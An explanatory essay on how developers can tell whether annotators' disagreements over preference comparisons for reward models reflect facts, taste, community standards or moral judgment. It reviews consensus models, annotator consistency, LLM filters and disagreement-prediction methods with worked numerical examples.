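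Agreement is more informative when it grows with expertise. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) describes a study in which the anthropologist Boster led people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Women agreed with one another more than men did, and Boster concluded that they knew more about manioc. That reasoning would be circular on its own, because he was using agreement to measure knowledge. But he also tested people twice and found that those who agreed most with others were also the most consistent with themselves, as one would expect if some people knew the names and others were guessing.

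This pattern suggests that there is something to learn, but it could be a convention or a shared mistake. A manioc plant's name is whatever the community calls it, so the experts' agreement points to a community standard. Romney and colleagues mention Garro's finding that older women and healers agreed more about diseases than younger women and non-healers did, but healers who agree about a disease may all be wrong about it.

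When experts disagree, the comparison could be moral, a matter of taste or an unsolved problem in science. Choosing the experts is also difficult. A developer who asks pharmacologists about a dose has already decided that the question is about pharmacology, and there is no equivalent profession to ask about assisted dying. Expert agreement is therefore most useful when there is other evidence of the experts' skill, such as predictions that came true.

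A developer could also show annotators evidence and ask them again. If people who chose the wrong paracetamol dose change their verdict after reading the package leaflet, that suggests they were trying to answer a factual question. No similar document would change people's verdicts on the goldfish poems. In principle this method comes closest to testing whether evidence would settle the matter, but the result can be misread. Annotators may defer to whatever the developer shows them, so some should get irrelevant material that looks equally official. People may also change their minds about a moral question because they learn a relevant fact. Someone might stop supporting a law after reading that it doesn't work, even though that fact alone doesn't settle whether the law is right. And people who distrust the source may not change their minds even about a factual question.

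### Who sides with whom, and over which words

If the same 40 annotators form the minority on many comparisons, their verdicts probably have a common basis. They might like short answers or share a political outlook. People who share a false belief about vaccines will also side together on many medical comparisons. The grouping shows only that a common basis exists, so a coder has to read the comparisons to find out what it is.

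Finding such patterns also takes many verdicts from each person. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and had explained each judgment. They removed as much of the sentences' content as they could, then trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57% of the time when given one judgment and its explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when given the average of 50 such pairs.

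Some of this accuracy may come from writing style, since one annotator tended to write longer explanations and another used the first person more. They also used the labels differently, and one answered "neither" more often than the others. People have traditionally treated this kind of task as having right answers, so a lasting personal pattern isn't enough to show that a disagreement is about taste.

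Developers can also ask annotators to mark the words that led to their verdict. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses such records from HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their label. They disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. On 405 of these (43%), all three agreed that the post was at least offensive and differed only over whether it was hate speech.

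Muhumuza and colleagues then checked whether people who disagreed about these posts had highlighted the same words. They measured overlap by dividing the number of words both people highlighted by the number at least one of them highlighted. For example, if one person highlights four words and another highlights those four and two more, the overlap is 4/6, or about 0.67. The overlap was above 0.5 for 58.2% of pairs of annotators who chose different labels, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

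Pairs of annotators who chose the same label overlapped about as much as pairs who didn't (0.568 and 0.586 on average, not a statistically significant difference). This counts against the idea that annotators disagreed because some of them had misread the post, but the evidence is fairly weak because almost everyone will notice an obvious slur in a short post. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that, with three annotators per post, they can't rule out that a 2–1 split came from one person's mistake.

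Even if all three read the post carefully, the overlap doesn't show which kind of comparison this is. They might have different moral views about when an insult becomes hatred, belong to communities with different standards, or have had to guess what the instructions meant by hate speech. Similarly, two annotators could highlight the same dose in a medical answer because one thinks it is right and the other thinks it is wrong. Low overlap may be more useful to a coder. If one annotator highlights the dose and the other a sympathetic sentence, they are probably judging different qualities, and the coder should split the comparison.

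### Testing for a shared answer key

Romney and colleagues developed the cultural consensus model, a more formal way to use agreement. They designed it for anthropologists, who often ask questions without knowing the answers. The jury calculation for the paracetamol vote needed a figure for the annotators' accuracy. The consensus model estimates that figure from how often the annotators agree, then uses it to work out the answers.

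The model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone and that people answer independently. Each person also has a fixed chance of knowing the answer to any question, called their competence (D), and guesses when they don't know. Suppose every question has two possible answers. Two people give the same answer if both know it, and otherwise they match half the time by luck:

chance of a match = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / 2

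It follows that D₁D₂ is twice the match rate minus 1, so the match rates among three people are enough to calculate each person's competence without knowing any correct answers. Suppose Ana and Ben match on 74% of questions, Ana and Carl on 70%, and Ben and Carl on 65%. The products of their competences are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, which is the square of her competence. She therefore knows 80% of the answers, and by the same method Ben knows 60% and Carl 50%.

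The model then weights each vote by the voter's competence. Ana is right 90% of the time, because she knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the rest correctly. Ben is right 80% of the time and Carl 75%. If Ana says "true" and the other two say "false", her vote counts 9 to 1 for "true", while theirs count 4 to 1 and 3 to 1 for "false". Multiplying the odds from the two votes for "false" gives 12 to 1, so "false" is ahead by 12 to 9, or 4 to 3.

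Three people's match rates can nearly always be explained in this way, but ten people have 45 match rates, one for each pair, and only ten competences. The numbers may therefore not fit, which makes it possible to test whether there is one key. Romney and colleagues use factor analysis to look for the smallest set of underlying patterns that would account for the match rates. If there is one key, a single pattern should dominate and everyone should have a positive score on it. A common rule is that the strongest pattern should be at least three times as large as the next. The scores have to be positive because two camps that give opposite answers to everything also produce one dominant pattern, but with positive scores for one camp and negative scores for the other.

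To check the method, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The strongest pattern was about five times as large as the next, and the estimated competences had a correlation of 0.93 with the students' real scores. The model recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a false statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most students marked as true and the model also classified as true.

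Romney and colleagues also used data from a town in Guatemala, where 24 people had sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. The strongest pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%, so these people clearly shared an answer key. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, the top two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. Romney and colleagues analyzed the other 12 separately, in case they shared a key, but those 12 didn't have one either.

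The group's shared answer key for contagion wasn't entirely correct. Of the 24 people, 17 said that polio isn't contagious, although it passes from person to person. This isn't a fault in anthropology, where the model is meant to recover what a group believes. It would be a problem for a developer who wants correct answers, because the model gives low competence scores to people who disagree with the group, even when they are right. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the model to language models, describes competence as a measure of agreement with the consensus.

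Judges can also share a key because their answers come from the same source. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), four artificial personas for each of 20 countries judged 310 moral dilemmas. All four ran on the same language model. All 20 countries' panels passed the test easily, with the strongest pattern typically more than 20 times as large as the next. Passing therefore doesn't show that the questions are factual, and may not even show that several independent judges agree.

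Factual questions can also fail the test. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios of 2.76 and 2.62 for two sets of answers about the capitals of US states, just under the usual threshold of 3. The ratios for judgments of whether lesions were malignant were much higher, at 10.26 and 6.73. If people know little about a subject, their answers contain a lot of guessing and little shared knowledge, even when every question has a correct answer.

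| Result | What might explain it |
|---|---|
| One shared key | Knowledge of facts, a community standard, a common taste or moral view, a shared mistake, or a common source |
| No shared key | Varied tastes or moral views, several groups with different keys, or facts that few people know |

Later versions of the model allow for several answer keys, and *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on one of these versions. Such a model could help if annotators belong to communities with different standards, but two groups can also have different keys because one of them is misinformed.

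The model is also hard to use for sorting comparisons because it tests a whole set of questions, and Romney and colleagues advise against relying on what it implies about any one of them. A developer would have to give the same people a long list of comparisons on a single subject, whereas MultiPref has only four verdicts on each pair. Romney and colleagues also exclude personal preferences from the model and say that such data need a different kind of model. A developer can reasonably use the test to check whether annotators share a standard for, say, polite forms of address, but it is less suited to finding which rows of a mixed dataset are about politeness.

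### Verdicts with little behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators often have no belief or preference to report, although the explanations for a split vote so far have mostly assumed that they do. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same survey question changed almost at random from one interview to the next. Such people have no stable opinion but answer because someone asked, and their answers are called non-attitudes.

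Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from two other problems. Annotators form a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so a different wording can change the verdict. A measurement artifact comes from the task, for example when someone misunderstands the rating scale or doesn't read the answer. They contrast all three with genuine preferences, which should stay the same despite a delay or a change of wording.

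The paper looks for these problems in real data by searching PRISM for people who had rated the same or very similar material twice. It counts two ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, as they were in 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%. This is a shaky estimate of how often people contradict themselves, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt, and giving different scores to different answers is not inconsistent. A second count in the appendix, which covers 43,933 pairs, puts the rate at about 55%.

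The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which a person rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once and gave different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and judged why the scores probably differed. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as measurement artifacts, and attributed the last to a genuine but unsettled view. One person typed "Hello" as a prompt and scored the model's greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 the other, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

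These classifications depend on what the conversation was about, because the scores alone don't show whether someone has no opinion or keeps changing their mind. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might sort the borderline cases differently. They also chose the 44 cases because the ratings were inconsistent, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. PRISM participants scored several answers side by side, so someone may have given a greeting a low score just because the other answers on the screen were better.

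Eight of the 44 cases involved factual questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues classed seven of those as non-attitudes. One annotator scored an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find) at 89 points and later at 15. Those scores are poor evidence of the explanation's quality, but the question is still factual. A coder should therefore record separately whether a verdict is worth keeping and what kind of comparison it belongs to.

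Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of wording with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They found three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings of a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request that mentioned suppressing the automatic shutdown. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between the paired prompts.

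In their most striking result, leaving out the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided that by the variation in the same person's ratings across random sets of prompts. They didn't ask anyone the same question twice for this result, so someone who thinks that some privacy questions are harmless and others are dangerous can get a high inconsistency score, even if they would give exactly the same ratings next week.

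The half of the annotators who were more consistent by this measure also rated prompts as more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. But people who rate nearly everything in a dangerous-sounding theme close to 100 will vary little within it, so the measure may partly reflect strictness. If so, removing the less consistent half would replace a mixed panel with a stricter one.

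The appendix describes how Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They don't say how many prompts these counts are out of. Since both halves produce reversals, some may come simply from using fewer people. A comparison with a random half of the annotators would show how many.

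Filtering by consistency also keeps people who are consistently wrong about a fact, and it can remove people who are torn about a moral question. It doesn't detect annotators who always read "helpful" in their own way. Inconsistency is hard to screen for in advance, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of it. They also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. Checking a factual verdict against a reliable source is usually better than checking it against the annotator's earlier verdict. For a moral comparison, the developer could record a changed verdict as undecided instead of deleting it.

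### When people can accept more than one answer

Ordinary preference comparisons always produce a winner, even if the annotators would have been happy with either answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by asking people to judge each answer separately. Twenty Malaysians read prompts based on local online discussions about subjects such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three answers from language models, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. They could accept all the answers or none.

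On 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three judges. A system that keeps only one winner would drop the others. For example, on a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three judges accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can make people appear to agree on a single best answer. They also suggest that recording only the winner can hide legitimate differences in perspective, such as whether to date Malaysia's independence from 1957 or 1963.

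Random voting would produce almost the same figure as the observed 79%, so that figure isn't evidence that the judges agreed about which answers were acceptable. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If each judge had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two of three judges would accept a given answer about 72% of the time, and this would happen for at least two of the three answers about 80% of the time. Even if we count only answers that all three judges accepted, 23 prompts had more than one, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

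The 79% therefore reflects how often people accepted answers, and doesn't show that they agreed on which ones deserved it. Their written reasons still suggest that many of them weren't answering at random. The study does show that people given the option will often accept more than one answer, as they did in 225 of 321 cases.

Three judges' votes are also weak evidence of what a wider population would accept. If two out of three accept an answer, a conventional 95% interval for the true share runs from about 21% to 94%. An answer that only 40% of people find acceptable still has a 35% chance of getting a majority from three random judges. With so few judges, ties are common, and 44 of the 107 prompts had no single most accepted answer. Chua and colleagues report that the answer in position A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, even though B had slightly more acceptances overall than A.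 If ties went to whichever answer came first, that could explain much of A's lead.

Three judges are enough to show that people can find different answers to the same prompt acceptable, and a coder can learn from their reasons about a perspective that the winning answer leaves out. Estimating how many people hold each view takes a larger sample, which should include people the question affects. Chua and colleagues assigned participants to prompts at random, so a question about one region may have gone to three people from elsewhere.

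Acceptability ratings would help show how strong the disagreement behind the original 60–40 vote is. If most of the 60 people who prefer A also accept B, and most of the other 40 also accept A, the disagreement is mild and either answer would serve most people. If each side rejects the other's answer, the disagreement is stronger. It could still be about either a fact or a moral question, because people reject answers they think are false as well as answers they think are wrong to give. Reading their written reasons may show which objection they had.

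## Sorting large datasets automatically

A coder who spent two minutes on each comparison would need more than 1,300 hours to sort 40,000 of them. Developers with datasets this large have to leave much of the work to software. They can ask a language model to read each item and label it, or they can train a model to predict how much people will disagree about it.

### Asking a language model for a label

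In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the values that the company's Claude models express. They first removed factual conversations, because answers to factual questions rarely show values. They identified these by giving each of 700,000 conversations to a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a prompt that describes four levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example of a request |
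|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purely objective: the same answer would suit any user | Name the capital of France |
| 2 | Mostly objective: established knowledge, with some choice in how to present it | Debug a function |
| 3 | Mostly subjective: the answer depends on the user's circumstances | Plan two weeks in Italy |
| 4 | Purely subjective: no answer is correct | Advise on whether to become a vegetarian |

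The model first answers a question from the prompt: "Can the response be verified against definitive standards?" If the answer is yes, it assigns the conversation to level 1 or 2, and otherwise to level 3 or 4. Huang and colleagues kept the 308,210 conversations (44.0%) at levels 3 and 4. This share depends on what people use a model for. In a separate sample of 14,841 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, the filter kept 62.1%.

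Six reviewers then checked the filter on 90 conversations. It had put 97.8% of them on the right side of the two-way split and given 94.4% the right level. The paper's main text gives 94% for the two-way split, but the appendix gives 97.8%. These results are good, but the sample is small. Two errors in 90 are compatible with a true error rate between about 0.6% and 8%, or roughly 4,000 to 54,000 mistakes in 700,000 conversations.

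The 90 conversations were also ones that users had submitted as feedback, so they may not be typical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The reviewers checked labels the model had already given, and people may accept a label they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

### What ends up on the subjective side

The filter's question resembles the first of the four tests, whether evidence would settle the matter. When the answer is no, the filter doesn't separate the other three kinds. For example, whether to become a vegetarian is largely a moral question and which of two cities would suit someone better is mostly a matter of taste, but the prompt lists both at level 4.

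Huang and colleagues print two conversations that passed the filter. In one, a user asks for proof that foreign-exchange trading is forbidden under Islamic law. Whether it is forbidden depends largely on what religious scholars accept. In the other, a user wants a shorter product title for some artificial cream cakes. Choosing a title is mainly a matter of taste, although the user also banned numbers and repeated words, which anyone can check. This mixture did not harm the study, which only had to remove conversations where values were unlikely to appear. But a developer who wants to treat taste and moral judgment differently would still have to separate the two.

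The question also sends facts that nobody can check, such as whether the number of stars is even, to the subjective side.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) adapted the filter for preference comparisons in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They were studying what makes language models prefer one answer to another, and they expected correctness to decide the factual cases. In their version, a model is given a single prompt and reply and instructed to answer yes if the request invites "opinion, preference, creative generation, advice, or other context-dependent interpretation", and no otherwise. A request for a poem about a goldfish and a request for advice on assisted dying would both get a yes.

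Wedgwood and colleagues applied this filter to comparisons from Community Alignment, PRISM and LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from two models. After they also removed duplicate prompts and non-English conversations, 27,734 pairs remained. They don't report checking the filter's accuracy.

Anthropic's larger study from July 2026, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, also covers only conversations in which the user gave Claude a "subjective task". It includes 309,815 of them, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes them as conversations in which Claude had to weigh trade-offs or make subjective judgments. Either description would cover both a choice of holiday and a dispute about abortion.

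A study in 20 languages raises the further problem that a model may label the same request differently in different languages. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested its method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages and couldn't rule out some bias. Developers can run the same check on a filter by translating a sample of comparisons and seeing which labels change. Most of the changed labels will be mistakes, because translation seldom changes what would settle a question. The exceptions are questions such as how to address a stranger politely, because speakers of each language set their own standard.

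Using several models doesn't guarantee better labels, because they may make the same mistakes. Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash choose the better answer in each of their pairs. The models agreed with the human verdict about 70% of the time and with one another about 82% of the time. Some of that gap may come from noise in the human verdicts, but leanings that the models share and people don't would also produce a gap like this.

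All three models also chose the second answer too often, although the order was random; Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61% of the time. The models were judging answers, so the bias may be smaller when a model only has to classify the comparison. An easy check is to run the filter again with the answers swapped and see whether the label stays the same.

### Using a platform's own categories

A developer may not need a new filter if the comparisons already carry labels. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted to rank language models by how well they suit individual users. They kept 10,794 LMArena comparisons from the categories "creativity" and "real-world", leaving out any that required technical accuracy, any that weren't in English, and any where the voter had called both answers bad.

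The resulting group also mixes different kinds of comparisons. Creative writing and literature is the largest of its 12 topics, with 18% of the comparisons, but the topics also include society and politics.

Two annotators rechecked 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases. Jia and colleagues take this as evidence that subjective prompts allow many valid answers. The result is weak evidence that the categories had picked out the subjective prompts, because comparisons with two bad answers had already been removed. Many factual prompts would pass the same check, since two models can both give the right dose of a drug and differ only in how clearly they explain it.

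Jia and colleagues also tested seven reward models on held-out comparisons. The models picked the voter's choice between 59% and 69% of the time, although the best of them scores 84% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that puts more weight on correctness. They attribute the low scores to the lack of any shared preference. They may well be right, because if users split 70 to 30 on every pair, even a perfect model without information about the voter would be right only 70% of the time. But careless votes would lower the scores in the same way, so low scores don't confirm that the comparisons are subjective.

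### Predicting how far people will disagree

The second approach grew out of work on information that reward models lack. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects verdicts but is missing from the data. Its example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The reward model has no data on customers' incomes, so it learns to score answers lower when they include information about the grant.

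Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of answers comes up equally often. Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and another 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model gives B the highest score even though 60 of the 100 annotators prefer A, and the scores don't show that there are two groups with different rankings.

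Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a range of possible scores for each answer. If the hidden context makes a large difference to how people judge an answer, the range should be wide. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the one that avoided responding to a harmful request. They trained a model on the two sets combined, without labels showing which was which. The model still detected the hidden context, and its scores were more uncertain where the two goals conflicted.

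Zhang and colleagues, who made their list of ten causes of disagreement by hand-coding, also tested whether reward models can detect pairs that people disagree on. They trained standard models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and measured how strongly each model favoured one response over the other. A model that detected disagreement would give each response in a divisive pair a probability close to 50%. They also asked a language model to judge the same pairs and counted how often it picked a winner instead of a tie. The table gives the MultiPref results.

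| Annotators' verdicts | Reward model trained on majority labels | Reward model trained on every verdict | Language model names a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one rejects the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 73% |
| Most call it a tie | 66% | 58% | 43% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Diverging, with firm preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 76% |

The reward models were about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. Training on every verdict lowered their confidence on all pairs by similar amounts, even though a 7-to-3 split should pull the model's prediction towards 70% for that pair. In HelpSteer2, models trained on majority labels were slightly more confident on agreed pairs (75%) than on diverging ones (72%).

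### Modelling the spread of opinion

Zhang and colleagues then built reward models that predict the spread of annotators' opinions. One gives each answer an average score and a standard deviation, then calculates how annotators' scores for two answers would differ. A difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training adjusts the averages and standard deviations until the predicted share of annotators giving each verdict is close to the real share.

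Suppose the average difference is zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer A and another 23% will significantly prefer B. A standard reward model would give A and B equal scores in both cases.

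The usual measure of how well a model detects divisive pairs is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For the standard models, Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between a pair's two scores as a sign of disagreement.

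| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Standard, every verdict | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Average and spread, earlier training method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Average and spread, new training method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicted share of each rating from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.648 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier training method uses only the winner of each comparison and ignores ties and the strength of preferences. It also made the model worse at its main task, picking the preferred answer. On MultiPref it did so 53% of the time, against 66% for both the standard model and the new version.

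Zhang and colleagues report that their best results are about 0.16 above the standard models. But the standard models did slightly worse than guessing, and the gain over guessing is only 0.115 on MultiPref and 0.148 on HelpSteer2. A large reward model called Nemotron scored 0.400 on MultiPref. Reversing its ratings, so that a large gap counted as a sign of disagreement, would give 0.600, almost as good as the new method. Perhaps people often disagree about pairs whose answers are obviously different.

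An AUROC of 0.648 is useful but modest. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 pairs divide annotators, and the developer sets the detector so that it wrongly flags a fifth of the other 880. If the detector's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, it flags 46 of the divisive pairs, misses 74, and wrongly flags 176 others. About 21% of the flagged pairs are divisive, compared with 12% in a random sample.

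Models have done better on a narrower task. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, used arguments on controversial subjects for which people had marked the underlying values, such as achievement or personal security. They trained models to predict whether four annotators would differ over a given value. The best one had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guesses. (F1 combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of cases it finds.)

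Homayounirad and colleagues also tried predicting each annotator's answers separately and looking for differences between the predictions, but this scored only 0.25 to 0.36. Errors in separate predictions can easily make annotators appear to disagree when they don't. If all four annotators agree and each prediction is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the four predictions will match in only about 66% of cases.

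The score of 0.80 may not carry over to preference comparisons. All four annotators had Western backgrounds, and the model did best on the values they rarely disagreed about. They also judged which value an argument appeals to, and two people can agree about that while disagreeing about whether the argument is right.

### Why predicted disagreement is not a kind

Even a perfect forecast of how people will vote on a comparison wouldn't show whether it is factual, moral or a matter of taste, since people can disagree about a fact and agree on a matter of taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues count noisy decisions, mixed instructions and real differences between people as hidden context, so any of these can produce a wide range of scores.

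Zhang and colleagues used their model to search WildBench, a benchmark of real users' prompts, for the most divisive ones, and read the top 50. In 21 of them, one model had complied with a request that another refused, and in 8 the prompt was underspecified. The ranking did not separate these two kinds of case, so the researchers had to read the examples to see why people might disagree.

Software can also describe how two answers differ, which is closer to what a coder needs. Wedgwood and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to represent each difference using a few of 32 features. GPT-5.1 described each feature from its five strongest examples, and a second model checked each description on 100 other pairs. Of the 32 descriptions,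 18 passed this check.

One of these features is whether an answer fulfils a harmful request or refuses on ethical grounds. Another is whether it talks about personal growth or about emotions and empathy. A coder could mark the first as needing closer inspection and the second as mostly taste, then work through the pairs in groups. But the features leave a lot out, and they predicted GPT-5.1's choices with an AUROC of only 0.61. They would probably also miss a difference between 4 and 8 grams of paracetamol, because two answers that differ in one digit have nearly the same embedding.

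### Filter, predict, then send the rest to coders

It makes sense to run the filter first, because a factual comparison needs a reliable source whether or not people disagree about it. A label based on the prompt alone can be wrong for the pair, so the model should process both answers, identify the difference that decides between them, and then classify whether evidence would settle it. It should also have an "unclear" label. Pairs that get this label, or whose label changes when the order of the answers is swapped, go to coders.

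The developer next predicts how much people would disagree about the pairs that the filter called subjective. If a dataset has several verdicts on each pair, the real votes are better than a prediction, but many public datasets have only one verdict or a merged label. The developer can leave pairs with near-unanimous predicted agreement for later, since the same answer would usually win whether they were treated as taste or as moral judgment. This approach works only if the annotators resemble the users. If too few of the annotators were low-income students, a model would predict broad agreement that the Pell Grant is not worth mentioning.

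Coders then read the pairs with the highest predicted disagreement and sort them into taste, community standard and moral judgment. They should also read a random sample of the remaining pairs, including those the filter labeled factual, to catch mistakes the filter made with high confidence.

Suppose the filter labels 20,000 of 40,000 pairs factual and 16,000 subjective, and leaves 4,000 unclassified. The developer sends coders those 4,000, the 3,500 subjective pairs with the highest predicted disagreement, and 500 others chosen at random. At two minutes each, these 8,000 pairs take about 270 hours, compared with 1,300 for all 40,000. But if 12% of the subjective pairs divide annotators and the disagreement detector is as good as the one with an AUROC of 0.648, it will flag only about 730 of the 1,920 divisive pairs. Most of the others will go unread, so it is better to use the predictions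 to set the order in which coders read pairs than to exclude pairs.

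## Contested facts

Many of the pairs that reach coders contain claims that people dispute in public, but a public dispute doesn't mean there is no correct answer. People argue about who won the 2020 US election, which the vote count settles. They also argue about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, which economists are still studying, and about when Malaysia became independent, which depends on what "Malaysia" means. A coder has to separate five situations that can all look like a disputed fact.

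| What lies behind the dispute | Example | Label | How to judge the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One political side denies a settled fact | Who won the 2020 US election | Factual | Against the record |
| Experts disagree | Whether a given rise in the minimum wage costs jobs | Factual, unresolved | By how accurately they describe the evidence |
| A term has two meanings | When Malaysia became independent | Factual on each reading, flagged as underspecified | Against the reading the user meant |
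| The event hasn't happened yet | Who will win the next election | Factual, with a date for checking | By the evidence so far, then by the outcome |
| True statements carry a value judgment | Calling a rise in border crossings an "invasion" | Often moral | After separating the facts from the judgment |

### Sorting the five cases

Joe Biden won the 2020 election. If one answer names Biden as the winner and the other names Donald Trump, the comparison is factual, but the coder needs a basis for this label that someone with different politics could check. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, argue that researchers often lack such a basis and risk calling a claim false because they dislike it. They point out that scientific consensus can change, that fact-checkers often disagree and that even experts who agree may share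 a bias. They suggest describing a claim more specifically, for example as one that fact-checkers dispute or that defies a scientific consensus. A coder can similarly write the basis, such as "the states' certified results", next to the label.

People can believe claims that are unambiguously false, so Uscinski and colleagues go too far when they say that nobody would. For example, people make mistakes in multiplication even though the correct product is easy to establish. A false belief shows that the truth isn't obvious to the person who holds it, but the evidence may still be overwhelming.

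A comparison is still factual when experts disagree, because evidence would settle the matter, even though nobody can yet say which side is right. The coder can check whether each answer describes the research accurately. If economists disagree about how many jobs a policy would eliminate, an answer that reports the disagreement is accurate, and one that says all economists agree it would destroy jobs is false, whatever later studies find. If both answers confidently pick a side, the coder can't yet tell which is more accurate, and the developer shouldn't train on the verdict as if it identified the more accurate answer.

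The coder should also check that the experts' disagreement is about facts. Two economists may both expect a minimum wage rise to eliminate 10,000 jobs and increase pay for a million workers, yet disagree about whether the higher pay justifies the lost jobs. Their disagreement is moral, so more research on employment wouldn't resolve it.

The question of when Malaysia became independent has two right answers because "Malaysia" can refer to two things. As Chua and colleagues explain, the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Annotators who pick different years may agree about every event in the country's history. The coder can rewrite the prompt as two questions, one about Malaya's independence and one about the formation of Malaysia, each with one correct answer.

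An answer of 1965, the year Singapore left, is wrong on both readings. An answer that gives both dates and explains them is usually best, unless the user has made clear which event they mean. Someone from Sabah might also object to 1957 as the nation's founding date because Sabah wasn't part of the federation then. Which event the country ought to celebrate is a question about values, and the coder should record it only if the answers disagree about it.

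A forecast will have a correct answer later. "Who will win the US election?" was a forecast in October 2020 and had a settled answer by the end of that year, so the label needs a date. Until the event happens, the coder can check whether an answer gets the current facts right and whether its confidence fits them.

A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast was better. Forecasts are commonly measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one answer gives a party a 60% chance of winning, another gives it 90%, and the true chance is 70%. The 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the party wins and 0.36 if it loses, for an average of 0.22. The 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the party wins and 0.81 if it loses, for an average of 0.25. The 60% forecast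 is therefore better on average, but there is a 70% chance that the party wins and the 90% forecast gets the better score. A developer would need many resolved forecasts to tell which model forecasts better.

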